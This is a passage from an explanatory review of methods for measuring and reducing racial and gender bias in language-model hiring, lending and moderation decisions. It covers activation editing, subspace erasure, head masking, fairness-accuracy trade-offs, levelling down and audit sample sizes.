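Karvonen and Marks edited four open models and repeated the hiring experiments with each of the four anti-bias instructions still in the prompt. The table gives the racial gap in interview rates, in percentage points, averaged over those instructions. A positive gap means a higher interview rate for Black candidates (or, in the college test, candidates with a historically Black college on their resume), and a negative gap means a higher rate for white candidates.

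| Model | Meta description: before | After | General Motors, top 10% only: before | After | College test: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −2.1 |

Most of the remaining gaps are under one point. The largest average gap is 2.4 points, for gender in Mistral, down from 6.8. The directions came from paragraph-long synthetic scenarios, yet they reduced the gaps in a very different kind of text.

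The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B.

Some larger gaps cancel out in the averages, but an employer would use only one instruction. When the prompt combined Meta's description with the request to check for hidden assumptions, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 percentage points, up from 3.6 before the edit. Each group had 222 decisions, so a 5.4-point gap is 12 decisions and could be partly chance.

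Editing also changed the overall interview rates of two models. With Meta's description, Gemma-3 12B had selected an average of 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates for interviews. After the edit, it selected 67% of all candidates. Mistral's rates had been 34% and 46%, and its overall rate after the edit was 33%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but that alone would normally leave the overall rate between the two original rates, and Gemma-3 12B's ended well above both. The published results don't compare the edited decisions with decisions on anonymous resumes, which would show whether the edit reproduced the model's decisions without demographic information or just shifted the rates for everyone. With short prompts, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

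### Race inferred from a college

In the college test, the only sign of race on an anonymous resume was an alumni group at a historically Black or predominantly white college. Karvonen and Marks matched the colleges by city, pairing Howard with Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta. The unedited models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by up to 13 points under a single instruction.

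The edit removed most of this gap using race directions taken from scenarios unrelated to these colleges. That is good evidence that the models were responding to race rather than to prestige or academic focus. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also edited random directions as a control, since any disturbance of the same size might shrink the gap.

The result also shows an advantage over redaction, which has to remove each cue separately. If all the cues feed into the same internal direction, one edit can neutralise them together. However, the edit over-compensated in Gemma-3 12B, where it turned an 8.6-point advantage for the historically Black colleges into a 4.5-point advantage for the other colleges under the legal warning.

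### Limits of the hiring experiments

The experiments compared only Black with white candidates and women with men. A single direction between two averages can't capture the differences among four or five racial groups, and the results may not extend to age, religion or disability. According to *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), alignment training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) shifts the internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds, but shifts those of race and gender in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer who edited only the race and gender directions would probably leave the penalty for disabled candidates in place.

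The study also did not measure whether the edited models chose better candidates. The resumes came with no record of who would have done the job well, so interview rates could be equal whether the models selected well or poorly. The knowledge test is a weak substitute, since a model can keep its general knowledge and still get worse at judging resumes.

The method also requires the model's weights and control over the machine that runs it, so Karvonen and Marks could not apply it to GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

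### A race subspace that transferred poorly

An earlier attempt was much less successful. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, edited two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models made yes-or-no decisions on invented university and job applicants, whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. For each set of qualifications, the researchers recorded the decision under all four races (1 for Yes, 0 for No) and calculated

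BiasScore = 100 × average standard deviation of the four decisions

The score is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every profile succeeds under two races and fails under the other two.

Nguyen and Tan trained a search to find a race subspace, a set of many directions that together carry race, instead of subtracting averages. They first gave the model one applicant's qualifications with another applicant's name to see its decision. The search then looked for directions where copying only that part of the activation from the second applicant's run into the first applicant's run produced the same decision as swapping the name. This worked 84% to 85% of the time at the best layers in Gemma, but only a little over 70% of the time at best in LLaMA.

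To remove the bias, researchers replaced each applicant's values inside the subspace with the average over all races, at one layer and only at the last token.

| | BiasScore before | After | Highest and lowest acceptance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | White 62%, Black 50% | Black 63%, white 58% |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | White 70%, Black 62% | Black 68%, white and Asian 66% |
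| LLaMA, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 | Asian 56%, white 51% | White 56%, Asian 50% |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 | Asian 83%, white 50% | White 85%, Asian 20% |

Bias fell by 57% and 38% in Gemma's two sets of decisions and by 33% in LLaMA's admissions decisions, but it rose in LLaMA's hiring decisions. In all four cases, the group with the lowest acceptance rate before the edit had the highest afterwards. The reversed gaps were small in Gemma, but in LLaMA's hiring decisions the new gap was about twice the old one.

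Nguyen and Tan also tried deleting the subspace by setting it to zero. This cut Gemma's BiasScore in admissions to 2.6, but in hiring it made Gemma reject every applicant. Deleting a random subspace of the same size had the same effect, so it was the deletion itself that broke the model, as with Gemma-3, and not the loss of race information.

The subspace often failed when the prompt changed. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4% when a subspace learned from admissions prompts written as a paragraph was applied to the same kind of profile in a bulleted list. A subspace learned from lists did work on paragraphs, reducing the BiasScore from 10.9 to 6.4, and one learned from admissions worked for Gemma's hiring decisions. In LLaMA, no subspace transferred usefully, and in one test the edited model accepted everyone.

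### What could explain the difference

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they measure bias. Karvonen and Marks report the difference between groups' average interview rates, in which a flip in favour of one group cancels a flip in favour of the other, whereas the BiasScore counts both. In Gemma's hiring decisions, the difference between the highest and lowest acceptance rates fell by 80%, from 7.5 points to 1.5, but the BiasScore fell by only 38%. This edit would have looked much better on Karvonen and Marks's measure.

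Where the edit is made probably matters too. Nguyen and Tan edited only one of Gemma's 18 layers, either layer 10 or layer 12, and left the name tokens unchanged. The remaining layers could still copy racial information from the name to the last token.

The size of the edit is further evidence for this. The race subspace had 500 dimensions out of 2,048 in Gemma and 1,000 out of 3,072 in LLaMA, whereas Karvonen and Marks changed one direction for race and one for gender. A subspace that large is likely to contain much besides race, such as the applicant's grades or how close the model is to answering Yes. The training makes this more likely because the search rewards any directions that flip the answer, whether or not they represent race. Averaging over that much information could easily disrupt the decision when the prompt format changes. An average difference between texts about two groups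 has less capacity to capture features of one particular prompt.

The models also differed in size. Some had 2 or 3 billion parameters and others had 12 to 27 billion, and larger models may represent race more consistently. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Pruning, which permanently removes parts of a model, can also transfer poorly. In *Breaking Down Bias*, removing individual neurons generally worked better than removing whole attention heads, but the benefit shrank quickly outside the original setting. A model pruned to remove racial bias from financial decisions remained biased in commercial ones. Karvonen and Marks's directions worked across prompts, which is encouraging, but they may not work in a new task.

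### Where models keep gender and race

If a model stored a demographic attribute in one place, a small edit there might be enough to reduce bias. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for such places in the open model OLMo-7B. They prompted it to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. For multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients it described were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States.

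They then ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model, took the activation of the word "Male" at one layer, and inserted it at the disease name in the original prompt. At layer 18, in the middle of the model, this changed every patient to a man when they at least doubled the activation's strength. The rest of the description changed little. An activation taken from "prostate cancer" worked too. It also removed the female pronoun from sentences about nurses and secretaries in 25 of 26 cases.

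Race was harder to change than gender. Inserting activations at an early layer and at several middle ones had an effect, but no single layer affected race as strongly as layer 18 affected gender. Inserting activations into eleven neighbouring layers at once worked better, which suggests that race information is more dispersed.

The same technique can reveal bias in a model's decisions. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered Yes 3.5 percentage points more often with an inserted female activation than with a male one, and 8.25 points more often with a Black activation than with a white one. When the prompt stated the patient's race instead, the racial difference was 4.3 points.

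These results are consistent with editing every layer, especially for race, but they come from one model. They also show where a researcher can insert an attribute into the model's computation, but the model may use information about that attribute from other places too. Karvonen and Marks found that the largest average gap remaining after editing was for gender, although gender was supposed to be the easier attribute.

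When an edit is applied may also matter, because race could influence another judgment before the edit removes it. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) compared sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by beginners to find a direction that represents a person's expertise. In a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task, pushing activations along this direction raised Gemma-2 2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. If race has already shifted the model's estimate of expertise, neutralising race at a late layer would leave that shift in place.

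It is less clear how much demographics shift the expertise score. Fuentes and Mueller report that gender, race and income all affect it, often without visibly changing how complex the model's answers are. But they also note that the race and gender differences in their main comparison were not significant.

### Switching off attention heads

Another kind of edit acts on attention heads, the components within each layer that copy information between tokens. *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffHeads, a method for finding the heads that contribute most to biased answers. The model answers questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning, and a judge labels each answer fair or unfair. DiffHeads scores each head by how strongly its output points towards the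 words of the answer. It then picks the heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and sets their output to zero.

For direct answers, masking the selected heads reduced the share of answers that a judge model rated unfair from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Masking random heads raised the share to 68.1% in Llama, so the choice of heads mattered.

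However, asking the unedited models to reason step by step brought the unfair share down to 22.1% and 3.5%, lower than masking did. The judge also counted a refusal to choose as fair, and a hiring classifier cannot refuse. Han and colleagues describe masking's effect on general ability as minimal, but Llama lost 6.65 points on a knowledge test and 4.17 on a mathematics test, and Qwen lost 2.25 and 1.82. The study does not show that masking these heads would narrow a gap in decisions about people.

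### Keeping demographic knowledge

A model that could no longer tell which names are usually female would be worse at translation and many other legitimate tasks. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether an edit can remove stereotypes without removing this knowledge. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Setting a feature to zero is safer than zeroing a direction in the raw activation, because a feature is normally zero when what it represents is absent from the input.

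Researchers asked Gemma-2 9B to assign a gender or race to 400 names, where there is a reasonable answer, and to 41 occupations, where any answer is a stereotype. They measured bias as the distance between the model's answers for the occupations and an even split among groups. They then switched off the 100 features per layer that most affected its answers about names.

For gender, this reduced the bias by 6.1% and slightly improved the model's accuracy on names. For race, it reduced the bias by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. So a model can lose part of a stereotype and keep nearly all of the related knowledge, although most of the bias remained. The racial skew shrank for engineers and developers but grew for janitors and carpenters.

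The choice of features made a large difference. Switching off only those race features that also correlated with the demographic labels increased racial bias by more than 95%. When Shan and Mueller applied their successful method to the education levels that the model associated with each occupation, education bias rose by 75.5% because the edited model defaulted to "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Choosing features by correlation instead cut that bias by about 31%.

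Making a model blind to race may even increase its implicit bias. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that alignment training makes models less likely to represent race internally when a text is ambiguous, and that these models show more implicit bias in word-association tests. This is possibly because a model has to represent race before any learned caution about stereotypes can take effect. If so, neutralising the race direction could disable that caution while leaving stereotypes that affect the answer by another route. There is little sign of this in the hiring results, since most gaps closed without reversing by much, but those prompts also contained anti-bias instructions. An operator could check by running the edited model with and without those instructions.

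## What the methods cost in accuracy, and how they compare with constraining the classifier

Prompts, erasure and activation edits act on the demographic information that reaches a classifier, and the operator usually finds out only afterwards how they changed the gaps between groups in its decisions. An older approach constrains those gaps directly, by training or adjusting the classifier to be as accurate as possible while keeping them small. The operator can then vary how small the gaps must be and see how much accuracy is lost.

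### Where the cost comes from

In the earlier loan example, each group has 200 applicants, of whom 120 are qualified in group A and 60 in group B. Suppose the lender's score is equally informative about both groups, and the lender can choose between two thresholds. The lenient threshold approves 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants, and the strict one approves 70% and 10%. The original lender used the lenient threshold for group A and the strict one for group B.

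That was the most accurate choice. In group A, the lenient threshold approves 12 more qualified people than the strict one and 8 more unqualified people, a net gain of 4 correct decisions. In group B, it approves 6 more qualified people and 14 more unqualified ones, a net loss of 8.

| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Correct decisions | Qualified people approved | Gap in approval rates | Gap in each error rate |
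|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Strict | 328 of 400 (82%) | 138 | 28 points | 10 points |
| Strict | Strict | 324 (81%) | 126 | 18 points | 0 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 320 (80%) | 144 | 18 points | 0 |
| Strict | Lenient | 316 (79%) | 132 | 8 points | 10 points, favouring B |

Both ways of equalising the error rates lower accuracy because the base rates differ. If the base rates were equal, the same threshold would be the most accurate for both groups, and equalising the error rates would not reduce accuracy.

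Some of the measured loss in accuracy may not be real, because accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels, which past discrimination may have distorted. Switching B to the lenient threshold approves 14 more people recorded as unqualified. If at least 5 of them would have repaid, the switch makes the lender more accurate, even though any test against the records will show a loss.

Reducing bias can also improve accuracy when the gap between groups comes from a misleading cue. If comments mentioning Muslims are often toxic in the training data, a classifier can learn to treat the word "Muslim" as evidence of toxicity and flag harmless comments that contain it. If the word adds no information beyond the rest of the comment, stopping the classifier from relying on it removes mistakes along with the gap. Something like this happened when Han, Baldwin and Cohn balanced their training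 data. The tweet classifier became fairer and more accurate, although the same treatment made the biography classifier less accurate.

### One point or a whole curve

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) compares such options using a standard definition, under which one classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and strictly better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of classifiers that no other classifier dominates. If the approval gap is the measure of fairness, three of the four rows in the loan table are on the frontier. The lenient threshold for everyone is not, because the strict threshold for everyone has the same gap and is one point more accurate.

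A lender can always shrink a gap by ignoring the score for some applicants. Rejecting everyone gives a gap of zero and an accuracy of 55%, since 220 of the 400 applicants are unqualified. Rejecting a random half and scoring the rest gives a gap of 14 points and an accuracy of 68.5%. Xian and colleagues use the straight line between an ordinary classifier and a constant one as their baseline. A fairness method is worth using only if it is more accurate than this baseline at the same gap.

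A fairness instruction gives a single point on such a plot. An operator who wants a slightly smaller gap can try another wording, but can't predict what it will do. A training penalty gives a curve, because it has an adjustable weight, λ:

training loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

When the weight λ is 0, training ignores the gap. Higher values usually produce a smaller gap and lower accuracy, and plotting both for classifiers trained at many values shows the trade-off. The operator has to retrain for each value, which takes little compute for a logistic regression on embeddings but a lot for a whole language model. The operator also can't tell from λ how large the gap will be before training. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) describes precise control of the balance as an open challenge for language models.

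Adjusting a trained classifier's thresholds avoids retraining it. Sakata and Fukuchi give the rule for the most accurate classifier whose demographic parity gap stays within a chosen limit. For two groups of equal size, the classifier approves members of the favoured group whose probability of being qualified is above 0.5 + t, and members of the other group whose probability is above 0.5 − t. A quick search finds the smallest t that meets the limit.

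The same mathematics explains why the last gains in fairness tend to reduce accuracy the most. Reversing the decision on someone with a 55% chance of being qualified reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. For someone with a 90% chance, the reduction is 0.80. As t grows, the reversals extend from borderline applicants to people about whom the classifier was nearly certain.

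The rule needs each applicant's group and accurate probabilities. Sakata and Fukuchi note that, in practice, adjusting a finished classifier often reduces accuracy more than building fairness into its training. Their method trains the classifier so that more people fall close to the decision boundary of its fairest version, where reversing a decision reduces accuracy only slightly. On real datasets, it was competitive with methods that need retraining for every setting.

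### Penalties and corrections on PaLM 2

*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, which James Atwood and five colleagues released in 2024 and presented at a workshop in 2025, compares prompts with both kinds of constraint. They used PaLM 2 S, a small version of Google's 2023 model, to detect toxic comments in Civil Comments. They counted a comment as toxic if even one rater had marked it toxic, so a false positive was a flagged comment that no rater had marked.

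Without correction, the prompt-based classifier wrongly flagged comments mentioning Muslims 1.89 times as often as comments mentioning Christians, and comments mentioning Jews 1.48 times as often. The embedding-based classifier was better at detecting toxicity but less fair to these two groups, with ratios of 2.24 and 1.71.

All three fairness prompts included an instruction to be as fair as possible when making a decision. The first contained only this instruction. The second specified decisions about comments on religious groups, and the third specified comments about a particular group, such as those that mention Judaism or Jewish people.

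The training penalty, MinDiff, applies to the logistic regression on embeddings:

training loss = classification loss + λ × distance between the two groups' scores on harmless comments

For example, the distance is zero when harmless comments about Muslims have the same distribution of scores as harmless comments about Christians. Any threshold then flags the same share of both.

The post-processing method leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a small second model, then adds that model's output to the classifier's log odds. Suppose the classifier gives a harmless comment a 60% probability of being toxic, or 0.4 in log odds. A correction of −0.8 brings that to −0.4, a probability of 40%. Training the second model minimises the same distance between groups, plus a term that keeps the corrected predictions close to the original ones. Training requires comments whose groups are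 known, but the finished model needs only the text.

Atwood and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a random toxic comment scores above a random harmless one, and plotted the trade-offs without giving exact figures. On the prompt-based classifier, post-processing made the false positive rates more equal without severely reducing performance. The fairness prompts either slightly improved performance without reducing the disparity, or reduced the disparity but lowered performance.

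The paper concludes that prompting failed because the false positive rates for comments about Jews and Muslims stayed about 40% above the rate for comments about Christians. That is hardly better than the original 48% for comments about Jews, but it would be a substantial improvement on the prompt-based classifier's original 89% for comments about Muslims, so the conclusion looks too harsh for that group.

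On the embedding-based classifier, the training penalty generally gave the best combination of fairness and performance, followed by post-processing and then prompts. An operator can't use the penalty on a prompt-based classifier because prompting involves no training.

The researchers also tested whether a correction would work on a model it was not trained on. They fitted the second correction model to PaLM 2 S, using a small public embedding model to represent the comments, and applied it unchanged to the larger PaLM 2 L. It still improved fairness, but it reduced performance more than it had on PaLM 2 S. A customer might therefore be able to keep an existing correction when a provider replaces its model, though refitting it would be better.

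The prompts were only three hand-written sentences, and a newer model might follow them better. All the results come from one model family and one English dataset. The language model classifiers were also less effective than the simpler ones published with Civil Comments in 2019, so the expense of a language model is hard to justify for this task.

### Correcting a closed model from outside

Xian and colleagues ran the closest later test on Civil Comments in August 2025. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and tried to make the decisions fair using only the models' answer probabilities.

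Their method starts from the theoretical result that the most accurate fair classifier needs only two things about each person, the probability of each label and the joint probability of group and label. So they ask the model for both. For the Adult census data, they use one prompt to ask whether the person's income is above $50,000. They use two more to ask for the person's sex, first supposing the income is above $50,000 and then supposing it is not.

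Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of a high income, a 20% chance that the person is a woman if the income is high, and a 50% chance if it is low. Multiplying these gives four numbers:

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Low income | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A logistic regression then recalibrates these numbers against real labelled cases, since a model's raw probabilities may be badly off for the task. Finally, a conventional fairness algorithm learns a small classifier that takes only the recalibrated numbers as input. Xian and colleagues tried three such algorithms, two of which, including MinDiff, build fairness into the small classifier's training. The third learns a weighted sum, with weights that equalise the true positive rates. This sum can, for example, raise a person's score in proportion to the probability that she is a high-earning woman.

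They tested the method on five datasets. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for the most accurate classifiers they obtained from the models' predictions or embeddings. These gaps indicate how much unfairness there was to remove.

| Dataset | Groups | Labelled training cases | Demographic parity gap | Largest error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 2,000 | 17.7 | 8.3 |
| ACSIncome (newer census data) | Race | 10,000 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
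| COMPAS | Race | 2,000 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| *Bias in Bios* | Sex | 20,000 | 9.0 | 49.0 |
| Civil Comments | Religion mentioned | 20,000 | | |

The Civil Comments results use a different measure, which weights each religion's deviation from the average false positive rate by the proportion of comments that mention that religion. A rarely mentioned religion therefore adds little to the measure, however badly the classifier treats comments about it. As a result, the results can't show whether newer models have ratios as high as PaLM 2's.

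The fairness algorithms generally beat the straight-line baseline on all five datasets, and the method worked with GPT-4o as well as with the open models. On the open models, a few elicited probabilities gave better trade-offs than the full embeddings, which contain far more information but need more labelled data than was available. For Adult, the method produces 4 numbers per person, while Llama 3.1 8B's embedding has 4,096. That is more than the number of training cases, so a classifier trained on the embeddings can easily fit noise.

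On Adult, the elicited probabilities did best with fewer than about 1,000 training cases. With more, a conventional classifier trained on the original census columns did better than they did, and with the largest training sets the embeddings did best. The conventional classifier's advantage at moderate sizes is consistent with what Li and colleagues found when they compared prompt methods with conventional ones.

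Asking the model about a person's demographic group usually helped. When Xian and colleagues left those questions out and used only the label probabilities, the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness got worse in nearly all cases on the two census datasets. Leaving them out made no difference on COMPAS because the models were poor at guessing race. On *Bias in Bios*, the person's sex could already be predicted correctly from the 28 occupation probabilities 88% of the time.

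The system doesn't need a record of anyone's group to make a decision, but on most tasks it guesses the group instead. An employer using this method would ask a language model for each applicant's probable race and let the answer influence the outcome. American law restricts similar practices, and in the European Union the guess itself may count as sensitive data. The method also raises the number of queries to three per person on Adult and six per comment on Civil Comments.

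### Levelling down

A constraint that requires equal error rates does not specify how to make them equal. In the loan example, applying the strict threshold to everyone is more accurate than applying the lenient one, so a method that maximises accuracy would choose it. The strict threshold denies approval to 12 qualified members of A whom the original lender would have approved, and it helps nobody in B, though it also spares 8 members of A a loan they could not have repaid. Under the lenient threshold, nobody in A loses an approval and 6 more qualified members of B are approved, but it isn't on the Pareto frontier.

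Philosophers call this levelling down. The objection to it, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces to Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp, is that reducing inequality is not desirable if it means making the better-off group worse off. Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues applied this objection to fairness algorithms in 2023. According to *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024), they observed that these algorithms often level down, and proposed limiting the harm to each group instead of requiring equality. *OxonFair* (2024) implements this idea in a software toolkit that lets users require, for example, a true positive rate of at least 0.7 in every group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that neither this "levelling up" nor equality settles which measure to apply it to.

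A guaranteed minimum also has drawbacks. The original lender already approves 70% of qualified applicants in B, so a minimum of 70% would leave the gap in place. A minimum of 80% would make the lender approve 14 more unqualified people in B to reach 6 more qualified ones. Whether this helps B's members depends on how much harm an unaffordable loan does. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining equality with a minimum for each group, which rules out levelling down while still limiting the gap.

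Some losses to the better-off group are unavoidable, however. Suppose the lender can fund only 168 loans, as many as the original lender made. It could equalise the error rates by tossing a coin to choose each applicant's threshold, approving 75% of qualified and 15% of unqualified people in both groups. Six qualified members of A would lose their loans, and three qualified members of B would gain one. *Resource-constrained Fairness* distinguishes losses caused by a limited budget from levelling down. Another problem is that the coin toss can give identical applicants different decisions. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines the morality of random thresholds and of separate thresholds for different groups, both of which the method of Hardt and colleagues may use.

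Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, replies to the levelling-down objection itself. He challenges a principle that some philosophers think it rests on, roughly that an outcome can't be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. If that principle is false, inequality can be bad in itself, and levelling down can make an outcome better in one respect but worse overall. This defends the value of equality but gives no reason to adopt the strict threshold.

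Another reply is that equal error rates concern how a lender treats people, not only how they fare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a view on which fairness requires caring equally about each group, and a lopsided balance of errors is evidence of unequal care. But the lenient threshold would treat the groups just as equally, so this doesn't justify choosing the strict one.

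The encyclopedia also describes a condition from Seth Lazar and Jake Stone that gives more practical guidance. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. This allows some loss in A in order to improve B, but levelling down doesn't improve B.

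The Google results leave this question open. A false positive rate ratio can move towards 1 because the classifier wrongly flags fewer comments about Muslims or because it wrongly flags more comments about Christians, and MinDiff pushes the higher rate down and the lower rate up. The ratio alone can't distinguish the two changes, so an operator needs to see each group's rate before and after the correction.

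### The methods side by side

The costs in this table come from different tasks and models, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Access needed | Group labels needed | Adjustable? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness instruction | Prompt | None | No | Unpredictable changes in strictness |
| Redaction or rewriting | Input text | None | By choosing what to remove | Lost detail; proxies often remain |
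| Asking a blinded copy | Prompt and a tool for extra calls | None | No | Slower and dearer; the model may override the copy |
| Stating the person's group | Prompt | Each person's group | No | Stereotyped answers; legal risk |
| Chosen demonstrations | Prompt | Groups of the examples | Partly, through the mix | Accuracy sometimes falls |
| Neutral sentence before embedding | Input text | None | No | Over-compensation |
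| Fairness trigger | The trained classifier or a similar one | To find the trigger | Yes, with a new search | Adds a false group signal |
| Linear erasure | Embeddings | To fit the eraser | Hardly | Lower accuracy where group and task are associated |
| Nonlinear erasure | Embeddings | To fit the eraser | Yes, with retraining | About 6 to 24 points of accuracy in one comparison |
| Activation editing | Model weights | Only texts about each group | Hardly | 0.1 to 3.7 points of general knowledge |
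| Training penalty | Embeddings or weights | For training | Yes, with retraining | Smallest loss in the Google test |
| Post-processing model | Answer probabilities | For training | Yes, by refitting a small model | Some accuracy; sometimes extra queries |
| Separate group thresholds | Scores | For fitting and for every decision | Yes, at once | Legal risk; may level down |

For a customer of a closed model, the choice of method depends mainly on whether they have labelled data. If they have several hundred cases whose group and true outcome are known, they can use post-processing to choose how large a gap to accept, and measure how much accuracy is lost. Without such cases, they can still instruct the model or redact the input, but they cannot set the size of the remaining gap or measure the loss of accuracy.

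## Checking whether the bias was removed or moved

After any of these interventions, an operator has to check more than the measure that improved. An auditor would do the checks in roughly this order, because the choice of measure and test data limits what the later checks can show.

| Step | False reassurance it catches |
|---|---|
| Fix the measure and the largest acceptable gap | A pass on a measure or limit picked after seeing the results |
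| Test on the real mix of people | A gap that looks small only because the test set is balanced |
| Compare every group and intersection before and after | Gaps that cancel out, or that close because one group lost |
| Vary names, proxies and surrounding context | Equal treatment only for the tested cue, or only in obvious tests |
| Compare each case with its blinded decision | Equal averages that hide many reversed decisions |
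| Probe embeddings within each task label, using nonlinear predictors | Erasure that stops only linear predictors, or works only overall |
| Repeat after any change of model or prompt | A pass earned by an earlier version of the system |

### Choosing the measure and the limit

An operator who calculates ten fairness measures after an intervention will probably find one that improved. To avoid this, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, chose their primary test before collecting data and corrected for making 36 planned comparisons. Plans sometimes have to change. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, registered four hypotheses before auditing models that assign urgency to emergency patients, then revised one criterion after a pilot and disclosed the change.

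The limit matters as much as the measure. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, re-analysed a 2024 experiment in which embedding models ranked equally qualified resumes under different names. For the model GritLM, they took the top 50 candidates in each ranking and compared white men with Black men:

impact ratio = lower selection rate / higher selection rate

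The ratio averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.042 to 1. A common US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, and 55.4% of the rankings fell below that limit. With a limit of 0.666, which the researchers derived from a significance test, the share was 20.7%. Someone who chose the limit after seeing the results could therefore describe the same rankings as usually discriminatory or usually acceptable.

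The average ratio measures how severe the harm is, and the share of rankings below the limit measures how likely it is. An employer needs both, because an average of 0.763 could come from mild unfairness in every job or extreme unfairness in a few. Wilson and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier sets of hiring results and found that 21 gave no measure of variability. In their own analysis, the 95% confidence interval for the average was narrow, from 0.759 to 0.768. Most of the remaining uncertainty was about which limit is right and how well the experiment represents real hiring.

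### How many people the test needs

Each group in the test set should have the same base rate as it has among the people the system will judge, since equalizing base rates across groups can hide most of a parity gap. The auditor can still sample extra people from small groups, as long as this doesn't change those groups' base rates.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the number of people required. With two equally large, independent samples and approval rates p₁ and p₂,

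people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For a 5-point gap around an approval rate of 50%, this is

7.85 × 0.50 / 0.0025 = 1,570 people per group

Other goals need more people:

| What the auditor wants to detect | People per group |
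|---|---|
| A 5-point gap in approval rates | 1,570 |
| A 2.5-point gap in approval rates | 6,280 |
| That a 5-point gap exceeds an accepted limit of 2 points | 4,360 |
| A 5-point gap in true positive rates around 50%, with a base rate of 30% | 5,230 |

The number in the last row is higher because only qualified people count towards the true positive rate, so the auditor needs 5,230 applicants to find 1,570 qualified ones.

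A small audit that finds no significant gap is weak evidence of fairness. With 300 people per group and approval rates near 50%, the margin of error on the gap between two groups is about 8 points in either direction. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing its own model might treat it as unfair until the data show otherwise.

Another safeguard is to plant a known disparity in the data and see whether the test finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran's test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. It measured a planted disparity of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval included zero, so the test could have missed real disparities of that size.

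### Why paired tests can need fewer cases

A counterfactual test compares two versions of the same application, so differences in qualifications, which add most of the noise when an auditor compares separate samples, cancel within each pair. The number of pairs then depends mainly on how often the two decisions disagree:

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of pairs that disagree − gap²) / gap²

If 10% of pairs disagree, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 306 pairs, or 612 decisions instead of the 3,140 needed without pairing. If 50% disagree, it takes 1,562 pairs, which is about as many decisions as without pairing. A model that changes its answer after any edit therefore needs a large sample even when tested in pairs.

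An audit needs many different resumes, even if it tests many names on each one. Vohra and Ravikiran used 480 applications in each field but based them on only 12 profiles, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to other kinds of applicants. The auditor also needs data on real applicants to measure the gap in outcomes.

### Every group and every intersection

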